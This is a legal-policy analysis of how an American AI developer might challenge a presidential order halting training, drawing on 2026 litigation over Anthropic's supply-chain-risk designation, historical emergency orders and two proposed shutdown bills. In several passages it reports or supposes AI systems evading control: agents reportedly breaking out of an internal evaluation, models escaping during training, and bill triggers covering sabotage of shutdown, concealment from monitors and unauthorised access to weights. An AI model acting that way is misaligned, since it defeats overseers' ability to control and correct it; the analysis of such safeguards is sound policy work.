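The best recent example of an American AI developer suing the executive branch is Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defence Secretary Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic publicly refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On the day of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

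Hegseth made formal designations on 3 March under two procurement laws. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 supply-chain law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under section 4713. Anthropic therefore filed both there and in California on 9 March.

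| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: refusal to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Latest position | Permanent injunction in force | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

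In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the statute. She rejected only some claims against particular agencies and Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks means Anthropic "manipulates" it, regardless of the company's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute.

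Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and in the latest reported step, on 18 November, the government urged the full court to deny the petition (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in Defense Department work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat (2026), in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

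Both cases began with a dispute over what the government buys, and a buyer normally has wide freedom to choose. A halt order would regulate a company's own business, so the government could not rely on that freedom.

### The order exceeds the statute

If the government used IEEPA or section 706 to order a developer to stop training, the developer's best claim would be that the statute does not authorise the order. A judge can decide this by interpreting the statute, without deciding how dangerous the model is. The major questions doctrine would probably also help the developer. Under it, courts want clear words from Congress before reading a statute to grant a power of vast economic or political significance, and neither IEEPA nor section 706 mentions AI development.

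The Anthropic rulings show how much can depend on a few words. Lin held that "adversary" and "subvert" exclude a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusion, but found that section 4713, a broadly worded security law, required no bad motive, and was willing to apply it to an American company whose intentions it did not doubt. A court that read IEEPA as literally might accept a small foreign shareholding as "any interest" in property, though the statute would still require a threat from abroad.

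The developer would also need to identify in its claim the exact limit in IEEPA or section 706 that the officials had ignored. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its technology, but mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. *Youngstown* was different because Truman claimed no statutory authority.

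### What the Administrative Procedure Act adds

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) lets courts set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or is arbitrary. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the Act. The Act does not mention him, and out of respect for his constitutional position, the Court would not apply it to him unless Congress expressly said so.

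If the President signed a halt order himself, the developer could use the APA to challenge only the rules and letters a department issued to carry it out. Even that is uncertain, because IEEPA gives its powers to the President, and courts have disagreed about whether the APA covers an agency using power he has delegated to it.

The developer could still ask a court to stop officials from acting beyond the law. But in 2025 the Supreme Court compared a related kind of claim against an agency to a "Hail Mary pass", meaning that it rarely succeeds. Such a claim requires a clear violation of a statutory limit, whereas under the APA the developer can also challenge poor reasoning and missing evidence.

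Officials can avoid much of this scrutiny by using export controls. Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on judicial review, so a developer that received a letter like Lutnick's would have to argue that the letter violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the export statute, not just that it was arbitrary.

Where the APA does apply, a hastily prepared order is vulnerable. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The rules required an assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, but the official who wrote the memo was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The official warned that Anthropic might disable its models during combat, but the company showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government stopped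 pressing the point. Hegseth also had to explain why less intrusive measures would not work, but records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California show only a standard sentence asserting that they would not.

Section 4713 has a similar requirement, and the D.C. Circuit found it satisfied. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the cost and delay of reviewing each military system that used Claude. A President could likewise defend a complete halt as quicker and safer than inspecting training runs one at a time. IEEPA does not expressly require the President to consider narrower measures, so the developer would have to show that ignoring them was unreasonable.

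### Due process

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of property or liberty. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against the government's reasons for acting without them.

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that officials must first disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing, unless they show a particular need for speed. Lin followed that decision nine days later. In September, however, the D.C. Circuit excused the government's failure to give Anthropic a hearing before acting under section 4713, because the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's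 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

An ongoing attack by a model would justify switching it off without a hearing. An order to secure a model's weights would also be justified without a hearing, because someone could copy them in the meantime. Stopping a months-long training run without notice would be harder to justify, especially if officials had spent weeks preparing the order.

A company that wins this claim might still not be allowed to restart its chips. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had treated Hesai unfairly but left the company on the list while officials reconsidered. A judge could likewise leave a halt order in force, and the government might then hold a proper hearing and reach the same decision.

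### Retaliation for speech

Whether or not a model's answers are speech, the First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for criticising them. According to AEI's *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*, the company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that it suffered harm serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the government would not have acted without the retaliatory motive.

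Lin found strong evidence of motive in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had increased. She also thought it telling that negotiations continued in private after the public punishment. The D.C. Circuit saw the same negotiations as evidence for the government, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy on AI safety and acted only when the two sides could not agree on a contract.

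A developer's chance of proving retaliation would depend on what officials had said about the company and whether they had treated its rivals the same way. Even a victory might be temporary, because the government could issue a new order for legitimate reasons. Lin's preliminary injunction expressly allowed agencies to take any lawful action open to them before the dispute.

### Payment for idle chips

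The developer could also seek "just compensation" under the Fifth Amendment, which the government owes when it takes private property for public use. This claim would not lift the order, because courts normally won't block a taking if the company can seek compensation later. A large claim would go to the Court of Federal Claims. The developer would probably have to finish its challenge to the order before filing there, since that court cannot hear a claim while another court is considering a suit against the government based on substantially the same facts.

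The wartime case *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) is a particularly unfavourable precedent for an AI company seeking compensation. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines it considered non-essential to close, hoping the miners would move to more useful work. The mine owners sued for compensation and lost because the government had not occupied or used the mines. A halt order would similarly leave the chips in the company's possession.

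The developer would reply that chips lose value quickly, so a long halt could destroy much of its investment. To decide whether a halt is a taking, courts would consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The developer's claim would be much stronger if a federal department took over the cluster.

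### The first requests to the judge

The developer would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which can suspend the halt for up to 14 days while both sides prepare. In an extreme emergency, the judge can grant the order before hearing from the government. The judge can also extend it, usually once. The developer would then seek a preliminary injunction.

For either request, the developer must show that it will probably win, that it faces irreparable harm without the court's help, and that fairness and the public interest favour it. If the developer gets the injunction, the government can ask for a stay, which would suspend the injunction and restore the halt order during an appeal. The government must make a strong showing that it will win the appeal and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also considers the harm to other parties and the public interest.

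Losing money is not usually irreparable harm, because the losing side in a lawsuit can pay damages. But a company can rarely recover lost profits from the federal government, so the D.C. Circuit (2026) accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, despite evidence that the dispute had made the company more popular. The example developer would have little difficulty showing irreparable harm if it had lost its customers or the use of an expensive cluster.

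Anthropic failed to get the section 4713 designation suspended. The judges called its arguments substantial but did not decide whether they were right. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against a court order that would make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a war.

A halted developer would have a stronger argument, because a judge who suspended the halt order would not be forcing the military to buy or use anything. The government would have to show that the developer's own work was dangerous.

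### Pleading catastrophe with secret evidence

The leading Supreme Court case on preliminary injunctions, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), favours a government that pleads national security. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because the sonar could injure whales. The Court removed the disputed limits, even assuming the harm to the whales was irreparable. It gave greater weight to senior officers' judgement that sailors needed realistic practice finding submarines.

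The legal tests contain no formula for weighing an unlikely disaster against a certain loss. Suppose officials estimate a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would do a thousand times as much damage as the developer would lose from a halt. The expected damage is ten times the developer's loss, so the halt looks justified. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected damage is a thousandth of that loss. A judge would need to know how officials had reached their estimate, and might be reluctant to guess at the probability.

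Some of the evidence might be classified, and IEEPA lets the government show it to the judge without showing it to the company, which makes mistakes harder to correct. In the Oregon charity's case, the Ninth Circuit said the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. Such steps would be valuable in an AI case, because the developer's engineers may know better than anyone whether a reported danger is real. The government can still protect a spy's identity, but it has less reason to keep the company from seeing test results for its own model.

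A judge could also reduce the risk by granting only part of what the developer asked for. For example, the judge could let the training run continue on condition that the company secured the weights, kept the finished model off the internet and gave government experts access. That would be a reasonable compromise if the danger came from releasing the model, but it would work less well if officials feared the model might escape during training.

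### How far judges defer on national security

Judges defer most to officials' predictions about threats, because officials have experience and access to intelligence that courts lack. They have less reason to defer when the evidence contradicts the government's factual claims, and after *Loper Bright* they decide for themselves what a statute means. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on helping designated terrorist groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, but warned that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." Judge Lin quoted that warning when she ruled for Anthropic.

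Lin examined whether the government's behaviour matched its fears. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national defence. The day after the designation, the official who had described the company as a threat told it that a contract was "very close". Agencies later discussed using its Mythos model for sensitive work. A halted developer could make a similar argument if the military kept using a model that the President had called too dangerous to run.

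Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The D.C. Circuit majority had a similar concern. It upheld the designation because Anthropic still trained Claude and could supply updates, even though the government no longer claimed that the company could interfere with the model after delivery. A court that deferred this much might accept a halt based on what a model could do, without proof that it had caused harm.

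### One winner, several halted rivals

Many lawsuits of this kind end without a trial, because the judge can decide from the documents once both sides have filed their arguments. If the developer wins, the judge can set aside an unlawful agency action, forbid officials to enforce the order, or both. Lin did both, partly because setting aside Hegseth's decisions would not have stopped agencies from following Trump's.

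In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court limited who can benefit from such an injunction. Three federal judges had issued nationwide injunctions against Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. The justices held, 6–3, that judges probably lack the power to issue an injunction broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

Suppose the President halts six developers and only the example developer sues. If it wins an injunction, it can resume training while the order still applies to the other five. Giving the developer complete relief might also help some outsiders. For instance, the judge could bar the Treasury from punishing the firm that leases chips to the developer, because the developer might otherwise be unable to use them. But a rival with its own cluster would have to join the lawsuit or file its own.

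*CASA* left open whether a court can still set aside an agency rule for everyone under the APA. If it can, one developer that defeated a general Treasury regulation could free its rivals too. Officials could avoid that by sending each company a separate letter, since setting aside one letter would help only its recipient. Class actions can also protect those who have not sued, but a class must normally be too large for its members to join the lawsuit individually, and there are only a few frontier developers.

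A victory could still set a precedent that helps the other companies. If the Fifth Circuit held that IEEPA did not cover training runs, federal trial judges in Texas would have to follow that ruling, but judges in California would not have to unless the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court agreed. In the meantime, the company most willing to challenge the halt in court could be the only one training.

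### Why a developer might not sue

The developer can obey the order while it sues, so the criminal penalties mainly discourage defiance rather than lawsuits. But it may still worry that officials could punish it in other ways. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic, he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

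Government contracts give officials another way to pressure a developer. National Law Review warned that, under the D.C. Circuit's reading, officials could call a software supplier a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Anthropic says the Pentagon's action has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A developer with large federal contracts might prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did over the June export order even while suing the Pentagon.

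Public opinion could also discourage a lawsuit. Anthropic gained sympathy by defending limits on surveillance and weapons. A company that sued to restart a model after a cyberattack would be asking for fewer limits, and its own safety warnings could become evidence against it.

Some developers might support the halt. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training voluntarily in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for regulation of all American frontier companies. A halt that stopped every rival would let a cautious developer pause without falling behind. That advantage would disappear if one competitor won an injunction for itself, so even companies that supported the halt might then sue.

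## What a legally doubtful order gains in time

A developer that defeats a halt order in court still loses the days its chips stood idle before the ruling. A President might therefore issue an order he expected the courts to strike down, so that officials could act in the meantime. On 3 August 2021 President Biden conceded that most constitutional scholars expected a new ban on evicting tenants to fail in court, but said the litigation would probably give the government more time to pay out rent relief. The Supreme Court blocked the ban 23 days later.

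### How long contested orders have lasted

Some contested orders never took effect, while others lasted more than a year. The last column counts days from the order or, for the tariffs, from the announcement. The government began collecting the tariffs somewhat later.

| Order | Issued | First rulings | Stay | End | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 9 April: restraining order refused; 29 April: injunction | Granted 30 April and 3 May | 2 June 1952, Supreme Court ruling | 55 |
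| WeChat ban | 6 August 2020, effective 20 September | 19 September: injunction | Refused 26 October | June 2021, revoked | 0 |
| TikTok ban | 6 August 2020, effective in two stages from 20 September (later 27 September) | 26 September: restraining order refused; 27 September and 30 October: injunctions | None | June 2021, revoked | 0 |
| IEEPA tariffs | 1 February and 2 April 2025 | 28 May 2025: tariffs unlawful | Granted until the Supreme Court ruled | 20 February 2026, Supreme Court ruling | 384 and 324 |
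| Anthropic export order | 12 June 2026 | None | None | 30 June 2026, withdrawn | 18 |

According to Korman's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the steel companies' lawyers reached a judge's home less than an hour after Truman finished announcing the seizure on television. The judge would not act without hearing from the government. The next day his colleague Alexander Holtzoff refused a restraining order, because he was reluctant to nullify a President's action and thought the threat of immediate harm too remote. The Justice Department then resisted an early trial, saying it needed time to prepare, so Judge David Pine advised the companies to ask for preliminary injunctions. He ruled for them on day 21 of the seizure. The appeals court voted five to four to suspend his ruling for 48 hours, and the Supreme Court continued the stay until it decided the case.

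Trump's bans on TikTok and WeChat never took effect. His orders gave 45 days' notice, and *United States Pursues Regulatory Actions Against TikTok and WeChat* (2021) describes how users, video creators and TikTok's owner used that time to go to court. Judge Beeler blocked the WeChat ban the day before it was to begin. The government postponed TikTok's removal from app stores by a week, and Judge Nichols blocked it on the new start date.

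The tariffs lasted longest, staying in place for 268 days after the trade court first held them unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the lower courts paused their own rulings, which kept the tariffs in place until the Supreme Court struck them down.

Legion, an Anthropic customer, filed the only lawsuit over the Anthropic order, on the eleventh day. Its complaint said the government had given Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic, when asked about the case, pointed to a statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter.

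### What decides the length

An order that takes effect immediately lasts at least until a judge can hear the case. Truman's order took effect within two hours and Lutnick's at once, but Trump gave 45 days' notice in 2020, which let the courts act first. Vague orders can also delay a ruling. On 15 September 2020 a judge refused a TikTok employee's request for an injunction. The Commerce Department had not yet said what it would prohibit, so the employee had not shown that he would probably suffer irreparable harm.

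Until a court rules, the length of the halt depends on whether the company obeys, and the criminal penalties make obedience likely. Anthropic obeyed within hours while publicly calling the order a misunderstanding. A company that obeys and negotiates may never ask for a ruling, and the order then lasts as long as the negotiations.

Once the government has lost in court, how long its order remains in effect depends on whether it gets a stay of the ruling. It got one in the steel and tariff cases but not in the WeChat case, where three appeals judges unanimously found that it had not shown imminent harm, according to the U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's *Ninth Circuit Denies Government's Latest Attempt to Ban WeChat* (2020). One reason for the difference is probably that a stay in the WeChat case would have shut down a service millions were still using.

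Courts often try to preserve the status quo while they decide. The steel seizure changed little from day to day, because the companies' own presidents kept running the mills. When the Supreme Court stayed Pine's injunction in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), it also barred the Commerce Secretary from changing pay or working conditions unless the companies and the union agreed. The two sides had just reached an outline agreement at the White House, but Korman reports that the companies would make no further concessions once they heard about this condition.

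A halt order would usually disrupt the status quo. The example developer has a training run under way and customers who use its models every day, so a judge who wanted to preserve the status quo would let both continue. If the company had not yet started the run or released the model, preserving the status quo would favour the government. A President who wanted the order to last would therefore do better to issue it before a launch.

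The government would also argue that a developer can resume a paused run from a saved copy, but nobody can recall a model that has escaped. The developer would reply that lost time is just as permanent. Legion argued in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact".

### A simple model of the delay

These factors can be combined in a formula. It is an illustration, and the numbers are assumptions rather than estimates from past cases:

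Expected days = c × [t1 + (1 − p)(t2 − t1)]

Here c is the chance that the company complies, t1 is the number of days to a first ruling, p is the chance that this ruling stops the order, and t2 is the number of days to a final ruling. A company that complies is halted until day t1, and there is a 1 − p chance that the halt continues until day t2.

Suppose c is 0.9, t1 is 14, p is 0.7 and t2 is 300. The second stage would last 286 days, and a 30 per cent chance of reaching it adds an expected 86 days or so to the first 14. Multiplying the total by 0.9 gives about 90 days.

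The order has a 10 per cent chance of gaining the government nothing because the company refuses to comply, a 63 per cent chance of producing a 14-day halt, and a 27 per cent chance of producing a 300-day halt. The average is about 90 days, but officials who planned on a three-month halt would most likely have to end it after two weeks.

The next table varies p and t1 and keeps the other two numbers fixed.

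| Days to first ruling (t1) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 83 | 136 |
| 14 | 38 | 90 | 141 |
| 60 | 76 | 119 | 162 |

The result depends more on p than on t1. Starting from the original numbers, lowering p by ten percentage points adds about 26 days. The government would have to delay the first ruling by about 41 days to gain as much.

The value of p is also lower than the chance that the government loses the first ruling, because the government may lose and still get a stay. If it had an 80 per cent chance of losing and a 50 per cent chance of then getting a stay, p would be 0.4 and the expected halt would last 167 days. Lawyers would find either chance hard to estimate. In 2026, two courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, which arose from the same dispute.

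The formula doesn't cover every way a halt can end. Lutnick withdrew his order before any ruling, and judges blocked the TikTok and WeChat bans before they took effect. The formula also applies only if the government eventually loses, because the halt would continue if the government won the final ruling.

A President who lost could also gain more days by issuing a new order under a different statute. Five months after the tariff ruling, *Small businesses immediately sue Trump over new tariff regime* (Anderson, 2026) reported on the next round of lawsuits. But a judge who had just ruled against the first halt order might act more quickly on the second.

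### What officials could do with the days

Officials should secure the weights first, because much of that work could be done in days and the benefit would outlast the order. Once the company had accounted for every copy and restricted who could open them, it would have little reason to undo those measures after winning in court. Inspectors could use the same two weeks to read the training logs and test the latest saved copy of the model. Clear evidence of danger would strengthen the government's case for a stay.

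In the 18 days of the June order, Anthropic improved its safeguards and promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for their research. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The promises are voluntary, and some of this work extended cooperation that had begun before the order.

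Congress could rarely pass a statute in two weeks. Even the fast procedure for ending a national emergency allows it 36 days. Three months might be enough if members already had a drafted bill and agreed on its main terms. Truman thought Congress would act too slowly, so he did not ask it to authorise the seizure of the steel mills beforehand. Congress passed no law on the matter in the 55 days the seizure lasted.

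The President could use a halt to show foreign governments that he was willing to stop an American company, which might help persuade them to restrain their own. But they would know that a judge could lift the halt within weeks, so they would have little reason to make lasting concessions in return. A short halt would be more useful for arranging an exchange of technical evidence than for negotiating a treaty.

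If officials do nothing with the time it gains, the order only postpones the problem. After the Supreme Court returned the steel mills to their owners, the workers went on strike for nearly eight weeks, according to *Steel Seizure Case*.

The value of the delay also depends on how fast AI is improving. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months, based on an 80 per cent success rate.

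At those rates, the time horizon grows by roughly a tenth in 14 days and by about 70 to 100 per cent in 90 days. In 300 days it becomes about five to ten times as long. A two-week halt would therefore have almost no effect on the general level of AI, although it could matter a great deal for one dangerous model. These figures are uncertain, partly because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range.

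The comparison also assumes that a halt stops all progress, which it would not. The developer's researchers could keep designing better training methods while the chips were idle and might recover some of the lost time. Other companies would continue unless the order covered them too.

### Costs and replies

The precedent could be the most lasting harm. John W. Davis, who argued for the steel companies in the Supreme Court, said the effects of a strike would pass but the effects of giving the President such power would not. Critics raised a similar concern in June. The R Street Institute asked whether the government now had a kill switch it could use on American AI companies whenever somebody reported a vulnerability. A later President could use the same method against a company whose politics he disliked.

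Defenders can reply that courts correct such precedents, as the Supreme Court did in 1952, but the correction can also make a later halt harder. If a President used IEEPA to stop a training run on weak evidence, an appeals court might hold that the statute never covers training runs, and that ruling would bind his successor in a real emergency.

A doubtful order could also make developers less willing to cooperate. CEPA, a foreign policy institute, noted that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and concluded that the "blunt kill switch boomeranged". A developer that expected similar treatment might share less with government testers. The shutdown also interrupted safety work, because the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access. Rozenshtein said that a long ban could reduce confidence in the American AI industry,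 and that controls on weights would make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

Anthropic's new promises of access suggest that cooperation can continue after an order like this. But they are weak evidence of trust, because the company made them while it needed the government's permission to sell its best models.

Rivals who keep working are a smaller problem if the halt is short. Fortune (2026) judged that Anthropic had returned the market to where it stood before the government intervened. After a halt of several months, customers might have moved permanently and competitors might have released better models. The government could reduce this problem by halting every American developer, but foreign ones would still continue. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the halt, because stopping one company can prevent a dangerous model from escaping but does little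 to slow the field.

Developers might also move or hide their work. A company that expected a halt could keep copies of its weights abroad, divide a large training run into smaller ones or rent a cluster in another country. It would have little time to do so after a surprise order, and a cluster large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. The risk would grow if Presidents used such orders repeatedly, because every developer would then prepare for the next one.

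The most serious objection is that officials should not issue orders they believe to be unlawful. The President has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and he breaches that duty when he signs such an order, even if a court lifts the order two weeks later. His lawyers would also have to defend the order honestly. In 1952 a government lawyer agreed with Judge Pine that he was arguing from expediency and added that it was "expediency backed by power". Korman writes that this shocked nearly everyone in Truman's administration.

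This objection also has a practical side. Companies obey quickly because they assume an order may be valid, and judges give officials the benefit of the doubt for the same reason. If a President became known for using unlawful orders to gain time, so that c fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and p rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected halt in the example would shrink from 90 days to 21.

A defender can fairly distinguish an order of uncertain legality from one the President believes to be illegal. For example, no court has decided whether IEEPA covers a training run that uses foreign-owned chips. An official who thinks the argument is reasonable may act on it and let a judge decide, especially if a model is already attacking other systems. This defence does not apply if the President's own lawyers have told him he has no authority. It is also weaker if officials have been watching the training run for months,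 because they had time to ask Congress.

Truman's choice in 1952 also suggests that a doubtful order may gain less time than a lawful one. Under the Taft-Hartley Act, a labour law he had vetoed, he could have sought a court order blocking the strike for 80 days, 25 days longer than the seizure lasted. A President worried about an AI model might likewise gain more time with a narrow order to secure the weights than with a complete halt. If p were 0.3 for the narrower order instead of 0.7, the order's expected life in the example would be 193 days instead of 90.

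## Whether these gaps are the main case for standby legislation

Standby legislation is a law that Congress passes before a crisis to give the government defined powers if one comes. The usual argument for such a law on AI is that the government may need to halt a model or a training run quickly and the existing emergency statutes do not clearly let it, so Congress should grant the power in advance. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, made this kind of argument when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), they complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

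### Testing the argument

Speed matters most when a model is attacking other systems or someone is copying its weights. Officials watching a long training run might have time to go to Congress. Developers may also stop voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A legal power makes the most difference when the company and the government disagree about the danger, as they did over Fable 5.

Officials can use a halt power only if they know which company to stop. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI's role emerged, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Until officials knew of that role, they would not have known which company to order to stop, even if their power to halt AI development had been unlimited.

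Existing law falls short for some halt orders but not others. The President already has fairly good tools for cutting off foreign customers and protecting model weights from foreigners, but very little power to stop Americans from training or testing a model on their company's own chips, especially if the danger comes from the model itself.

Even so, Congress should fill the gap only if it could not act in time during an emergency and officials would use a standby power well. Congress probably would be too slow, since it passed nothing in the 55 days of the steel seizure. Whether officials would use the power well is less certain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry. A law that merely allowed his officials to halt a developer might go unused for the rest of his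 term.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power. It covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company would have to comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

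Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a new model for a year or more. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. The Secretary could correct this, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of companies and systems by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of these incidents had occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

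- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

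The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be proportionate to the incident. It may require the company to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off all users or particular accounts, or shut the system down. The company must preserve the weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials then check compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

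The bill does not mention training among these orders, and it reads most naturally as covering models in use. Officials could still try to apply it to training, since the list of orders is not exhaustive. In the later stages of training, a model often learns by producing answers or carrying out practice tasks, which requires inference. An order to stop inference could interrupt those stages, but not the earlier stage, in which the model learns from stored text.

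It is also unclear whether the bill covers systems used only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those a company offers to third parties. But the bill's text defines a covered system only by its computing cost and applies the third-party test to the company. A developer that already sold one large model might therefore have to switch off another that it used only internally.

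Lieu and Moran said their bill addressed the problems behind both the Anthropic order and the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have authorised a shutdown in either case. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said its agents broke out during an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes structured testing. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill does not settle that. In Anthropic's case, nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model escaping control, so the Secretary would have struggled to identify a covered incident.

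A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

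### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill on the same day. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The power would apply to any company, whatever its revenue, that had trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so the example developer could receive an order during its first large training run.

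The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. The Secretary can act before anything has gone wrong, even if no foreigner is involved. An order can also be conditional on particular security measures, so the Secretary could suspend a training run until the company secured the weights.

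The Secretary issues orders in two stages, provisional and final. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary determination. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest. To keep the halt in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

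At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it when those conditions are met. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must expedite the case.

No court can review the evidence for a provisional order before a final one is issued. A company could therefore lose about six weeks of training before a judge considered whether the danger was real. This delay would be lawful, and it is three times the two-week wait assumed in the earlier example of a doubtful IEEPA order. The bill still allows claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear that a company could use this exception to argue that the Secretary was punishing it for its speech.

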